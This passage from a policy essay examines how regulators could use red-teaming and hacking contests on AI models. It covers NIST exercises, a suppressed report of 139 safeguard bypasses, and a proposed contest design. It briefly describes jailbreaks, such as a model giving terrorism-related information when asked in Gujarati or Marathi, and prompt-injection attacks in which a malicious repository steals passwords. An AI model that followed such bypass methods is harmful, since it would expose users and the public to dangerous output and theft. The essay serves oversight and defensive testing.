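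The White House supported the 2023 challenge, but no regulator seems to have acted on the published conversations, which omit the companies' names. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their own red-teaming. President Trump has since rescinded the order, according to the text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA.

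In September and October 2024, NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an online exercise open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports 457 participants, who tried to make a film guide reveal spoilers, a meal planner give harmful food advice, and a travel planner state falsehoods. The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, which made the exercise safe to open to the public. But developers have little reason to train a model hard against revealing spoilers, so a regulator could learn only a little from this task about how well a model withholds dangerous information.

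NIST published a report on this pilot a year later. An abstract by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, says that five organisations submitted seven applications. Besides red-teaming, NIST used a fixed list of prompts and a field test, in which people used the applications normally. In the example scores from NIST (2025), where 10 is the highest risk, each method gave the worst result for a different application:

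| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scoring method is experimental, and three applications is a very small sample. Still, by NIST's measure, a regulator who had only the red-teaming scores would have underestimated the risk of two of the three.

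The follow-up exercise, in October 2024, was more like a security test. Humane Intelligence invited participants from among the 30 best scorers to a conference in Virginia, where they attacked products that four companies had volunteered. About 40 people took part, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relies on reporting by Wired. The participants found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. For example, Meta's Llama model gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in languages such as Gujarati or Marathi.

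The government never released the report on that exercise, so the people who use these products could not learn from the government about the flaws it had helped to find. Several people told Wired that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and a former NIST employee said that publishing such work had also been very difficult under President Biden. NIST declined to comment. A participant's web page, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the report never appeared and hints at the same reason. Kennedy and colleagues, who include the organisers, described the exercise in 2025 without giving the results.

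Singapore got more practical use out of its event. Its media and technology regulator worked with Humane Intelligence in late 2024 on a challenge about cultural bias in nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues, one of whom works for the regulator, report that the challenge produced data for new tests the government is developing. This is partly the regulator's own account, but the claim is modest and the results can support this use.

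The British government's AI Security Institute helped run the 2025 agent competition, which paid out $171,800 in prizes according to Gray Swan (2025). The institute is a research body, so it could learn from the results but could not order developers to act on them. CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, has a similar role. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that the centre will receive data from the later Arena, including contestants' attack strategies, and use it to improve its own security tests. It also suggests that competitions could help customers compare the risks of different models.

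The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that CAISI, the defence, energy and homeland security departments, and the National Science Foundation organise a hackathon at which American academics would test AI systems for security flaws and other problems. CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI* took this to mean crowdsourced testing.

There is little sign that the hackathon has happened. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that 33 of the plan's 103 recommendations were not publicly verifiable by late August 2026, and its discussion of progress doesn't mention a hackathon. The government did start the research programme that the plan proposed alongside the hackathon, which DARPA's *AI Forge* describes. Muncaster's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (2026) reports that British government departments found hundreds of flaws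 at "AI hackathons", but they seem to have used AI models to look for flaws in other systems rather than test the models themselves.

### What current law allows

No law in force in the EU or California appears to give contest results a formal role, and neither do the main bills before the US Congress. The EU laws come closest, because they give officials powers that a contest result could help trigger.

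The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't require outsiders to do the testing. The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists bug bounties (standing rewards for reporting flaws) and community-driven evaluations among the ways to monitor a model after its release. A developer could therefore cite a public contest as part of its compliance, and would probably choose one in which its model did well.

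The Act is more useful to a regulator who wants to follow up a bad result. If a panel of independent scientists suspects that a model poses a specific risk, it can alert the European Commission. The Commission can then demand access to the model, evaluate it or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce the risk. Contest results could support such an alert, but the Commission would still have to do its own assessment, much as Virginia did.

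The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices more generally. Since September 2026, makers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. A contest demonstration doesn't trigger this duty, because the law requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw without the owner's permission. In the SharePoint case, the duty would have begun with the attacks in July, not with Khoa's demonstration in May. But anyone may report a flaw voluntarily, so an organiser could send the authorities its results.

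This law will matter more from December 2027, when its other main duties begin. Makers will have to fix flaws without delay and will not be allowed to sell products with known exploitable flaws. A maker that has received a working exploit from Pwn2Own would find it hard to deny knowing about the flaw.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish their safety protocols and protect whistleblowers, according to ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup*. Large developers must also disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks. A company could mention a contest in that disclosure, but the law doesn't require it to hold one or report what contestants found.

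Three major proposals were pending in Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would go furthest towards licensing, since developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A separate bill text published by the Senate Commerce Committee would write CAISI into law and define AI red-teaming. A regulator could probably use contests as one kind of evaluation under any of these, but it would have to decide for itself how much weight to give them.

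The federal government relies on voluntary testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that in August the White House completed a framework for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The National Security Agency helps lead the programme, but its deputy director would not say which companies had joined, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. These tests treat the model as the attacker, so they don't show how easily somebody else could hijack it.

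A US presidential task force is also discussing how AI developers should share information about safety incidents, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026). If the task force settles on a reporting system, it would be sensible to include serious contest findings, labeled separately from real attacks.

### Five ways to use a result

A regulator could use contest results for five purposes, which need very different evidence.

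| Use | What the regulator has to believe | Can a contest show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | The product may have a serious flaw | Yes |
| Ordering a repair | The version people use has a serious flaw | Yes, if the regulator can repeat the attack |
| Setting standards | Many products share a type of flaw | In part |
| Ranking products | One product is safer than another | Only if both faced equal effort |
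| Granting approval | No serious flaw remains | No |

One credible break-in is enough for a regulator to open an inquiry, because the inquiry is meant to find out whether the claim is true. If the claim is false, the maker loses some staff time and the regulator drops the matter. Virginia used the Voting Village this way. A single jailbreak of a chatbot would be weaker grounds, since nearly every model sometimes produces output it shouldn't, but a method that works repeatedly on a product with access to people's email would justify asking the maker a few questions.

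Before ordering a repair, a regulator should reproduce the attack on the current version, because the order can cost the company a lot of money. This is fairly easy after Pwn2Own, because the organiser already holds the exploit. The regulator should also have somebody attack the repair, since it may be incomplete, as Microsoft's SharePoint patch was.

Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to deal with because no maker can patch them completely, so no maker could obey an order to "fix prompt injection". A regulator could instead require coding agents to ask before sending files to unknown addresses. Makers could obey that rule, and regulators could check that they had, because ordinary software can enforce it.

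Governments can also restrict a product instead of ordering a repair. In June 2026, the US government temporarily limited foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos model after the company's partners reported jailbreaks that undermined its safeguards, according to the Wilson Center. A contest could produce the same kind of finding. If officials are willing to act that fast, they need a reliable way to check a jailbreak within days.

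When regulators set standards, they are looking for mistakes that keep recurring, so it doesn't matter much which company made them or how often each attack worked. Contests are quite good at finding such mistakes. In Berlin, contestants broke several coding agents in similar ways, which would justify a rule about what an agent may do with an unfamiliar folder before the user trusts it. Contestants can also test a draft standard. At the unpublished American exercise, they had to use NIST's list of AI risks, and some of its categories were reportedly too vague to apply.

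A standard could end up covering only the attacks known when it was written. NIST warns in its guidance on agent hijacking that tests have to adapt, because new attacks can succeed against a system that resists known ones. A rule limiting an agent's file access will probably stay useful longer than a list of prompts the agent must refuse.

**Ranking products.** Contest attackers adapt to each product but rarely put equal effort into all of them. A standard test gives every product the same questions, but it can't adapt to a product's defences. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, described in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), grades models on data that only NIST holds, so developers can't train their models on the answers. A regulator would do best to use both methods and publish broad grades, because small differences in rank are likely to be noise. In its 2025 report,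 NIST warned readers not to compare the scores of its three example applications, because each had done a different task.

**Granting approval.** Surviving a contest is poor evidence that a product is safe. Suppose that 80% of products have a serious flaw and that a contest finds it 60% of the time. Out of 100 products, the contest would find the flaw in 48 and miss it in 32, and the other 20 would have no serious flaw. A regulator who approved every survivor would approve 52 products, and 32 of them (62%) would have a serious flaw. If the contest found 95% of such flaws, the figure would fall to 17%, which is still high for a licence. Nobody knows the detection rate of any current contest.

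A regulator can use a contest result to refuse approval, since one serious enough flaw is a reason to withhold it. Approval goes out of date. Cortés told Congress that Virginia required no further tests for a voting machine to stay certified, and he asked for periodic security testing. AI products change far more often than voting machines, so approval based on a contest would need an expiry date or a new test after each major update.

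### The case for contests and the case against

Independence is the best reason for a regulator to look at contests. The makers of the voting machines at DEF CON did not choose who attacked the machines or what tools they used. A company's own red team may be more skilled, but the company decides what to publish. Kennedy and colleagues add that in-house testers tend to look for harms that developers have already listed, and may miss those that users would name. The attacks on Llama in Gujarati and Marathi support this, because a team without speakers of those languages could easily have missed them.

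Contests can also prompt officials to act quickly. Virginia spent ten years phasing out its paperless voting machines through ordinary legislation, then finished within about six weeks of DEF CON's Voting Village. The comparison slightly overstates DEF CON's effect, since the earlier laws had made the last step much smaller. But the public demonstration gave officials a reason to act immediately, which a long series of technical studies had not.

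The third argument is realism. CAISI says that competitions give a better chance to measure how well defences work against attackers who keep changing their methods. I find this convincing for the attack itself but less so for the setting, because most contests leave out the customers' own defences and the difficulty a real attacker has in reaching a victim.

Contestants decide whether to enter and which targets to attack, so the results provide more evidence about targets that are popular or pay well than about dangerous ones. A regulator could correct for that if it knew how contestants made these choices. It would be harder to correct for how people would behave once the results had legal force.

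A maker that does badly at Pwn2Own currently suffers some embarrassment and gets a free bug report. If a bad result could lead to a fine, the maker would have good reason to enter a specially hardened version, release an update the night before, or pay a promising contestant more than the prize not to compete. Rivals could also interfere, for instance by funding a large prize for attacks on a competitor's product. There is little evidence that any of this happens now, but makers and their rivals currently have little to gain from it.

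Makers could also refuse to take part. The companies in the American exercise had volunteered, and the federal government's current tests are voluntary as well. If a regulator punished companies that volunteered, companies would soon stop volunteering. This was less of a problem for the Voting Village because its organisers could get machines without the makers' help. Anyone can do the same with a robot or a program that runs on a laptop. But a hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and the developer can close a tester's account. To test hosted models, a regulator would need a legal right of access like the one in the EU AI Act. Cortés asked for something similar when he urged Congress to make voting-machine vendors supply equipment for testing on request.

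### A contest built for regulators

Most of these problems come from how current contests work, and a regulator could design a better contest. For example, it might want to compare two coding agents by how easily an attacker could use a malicious repository to steal a developer's passwords.

A contest that regulators could rely on would first require each maker to name the version it was entering and promise not to change the model, the filters or the server settings until the contest ended. This would prevent a last-minute update from making a product look secure, as one did for the Brother printer in Ireland. The tested version may be out of date when the results appear, so the regulator should rerun the winning attacks on whatever version is on sale by then.

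The rules would state the full threat model. Here the attacker controls everything in the repository and nothing else, and the developer asks for an ordinary bug fix and approves no unusual request. An attack succeeds if a password leaves the machine, whether or not the developer notices. It counts whether the attacker fooled the model or exploited a bug in the software around it, since the developer loses the password either way. Pwn2Own and the prompt competitions, by contrast, each leave out much of what the other tests.

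Next, the organiser would log every attempt and the effort behind it. NIST asked its red-teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort they had needed, on a scale from one to five. Those are the right questions, but people forget failed attempts, so software should count them. Contestants would also record the hours they spent preparing, because a ten-minute demonstration can depend on months of work. The regulator could then report that nobody had succeeded in, say, 2,000 hours of skilled work, which is more informative than reporting only that nobody had succeeded.

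Recruiting the attackers would reduce the problem of self-selection. NIST and Humane Intelligence provide a good model. Anyone could enter their first round, and the best scorers went on to the second. A regulator could recruit separate groups of security specialists and ordinary programmers, add an automated attacker, and assign people to products at random. It would pay them for their time as well as for success, so that nobody abandoned a harder product for an easier prize.

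The number of people needed depends on how fine a difference the regulator wants to detect. For two products with true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for the number of attempts on each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level. For rates of 1% and 2%, *n* is about 2,300. But the formula assumes independent attempts, and one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. If each person makes *m* attempts and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the regulator has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 50 attempts each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so each product would need about 13,600 attempts, from 273 people instead of 46.

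If each tester worked for one day at $400, wages would come to about $109,000 per product. That is a lot compared with the $171,800 in prizes for the whole 2025 agent competition, which covered 22 models. Looking only for large differences would be much cheaper. The regulator would need only about 33 people per product to distinguish a 1% rate from a 5% rate, which is another reason to publish broad grades.

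Independent judges would decide which attacks had succeeded, without knowing whose product was attacked. They should have no financial tie to the makers or sponsors, and both makers and contestants should be able to appeal. Judges also need practice. In NIST's pilot, graders giving yes-or-no answers said that an application had broken its rules 29% of the time before calibration, a step meant to align their standards, and 18% of the time in the calibrated results. The calibrated set was less than half the size, so part of the drop may come from which conversations it covered. Still, a change of that size could move a product from one grade to another. In the password example, a program could do most of the judging by checking whether the password left the machine.

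The regulator would schedule a repeat contest before the first one began. Some time after the makers had released their fixes, testers would rerun the same attacks to check whether the fixes worked, and new attackers would look for ways around them. If the regulator kept some tasks unchanged and included the old product versions in the new contest, it could tell whether a change in results came from better products or better attackers. Makers would also gain less by preparing for a single week, since they would know that the testers were coming back.

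Finally, the regulator would delay publishing the technical details but set the date in advance. The regulator and the maker would receive the details at once, and the regulator would publish a short summary with the versions tested, the number of attempts and the number of successes. The details would follow after 90 days, or somewhat later if a repair was taking longer and customers were still exposed. Virginia kept its test report confidential because other states still used some of the same machines. That was a fair reason in 2017, but a report with no release date can stay secret long after the last machine is retired. Setting the date by law before anyone knew the results would also make it harder for a company or a new administration to suppress them, as seems to have happened to the report on the 139 attacks.
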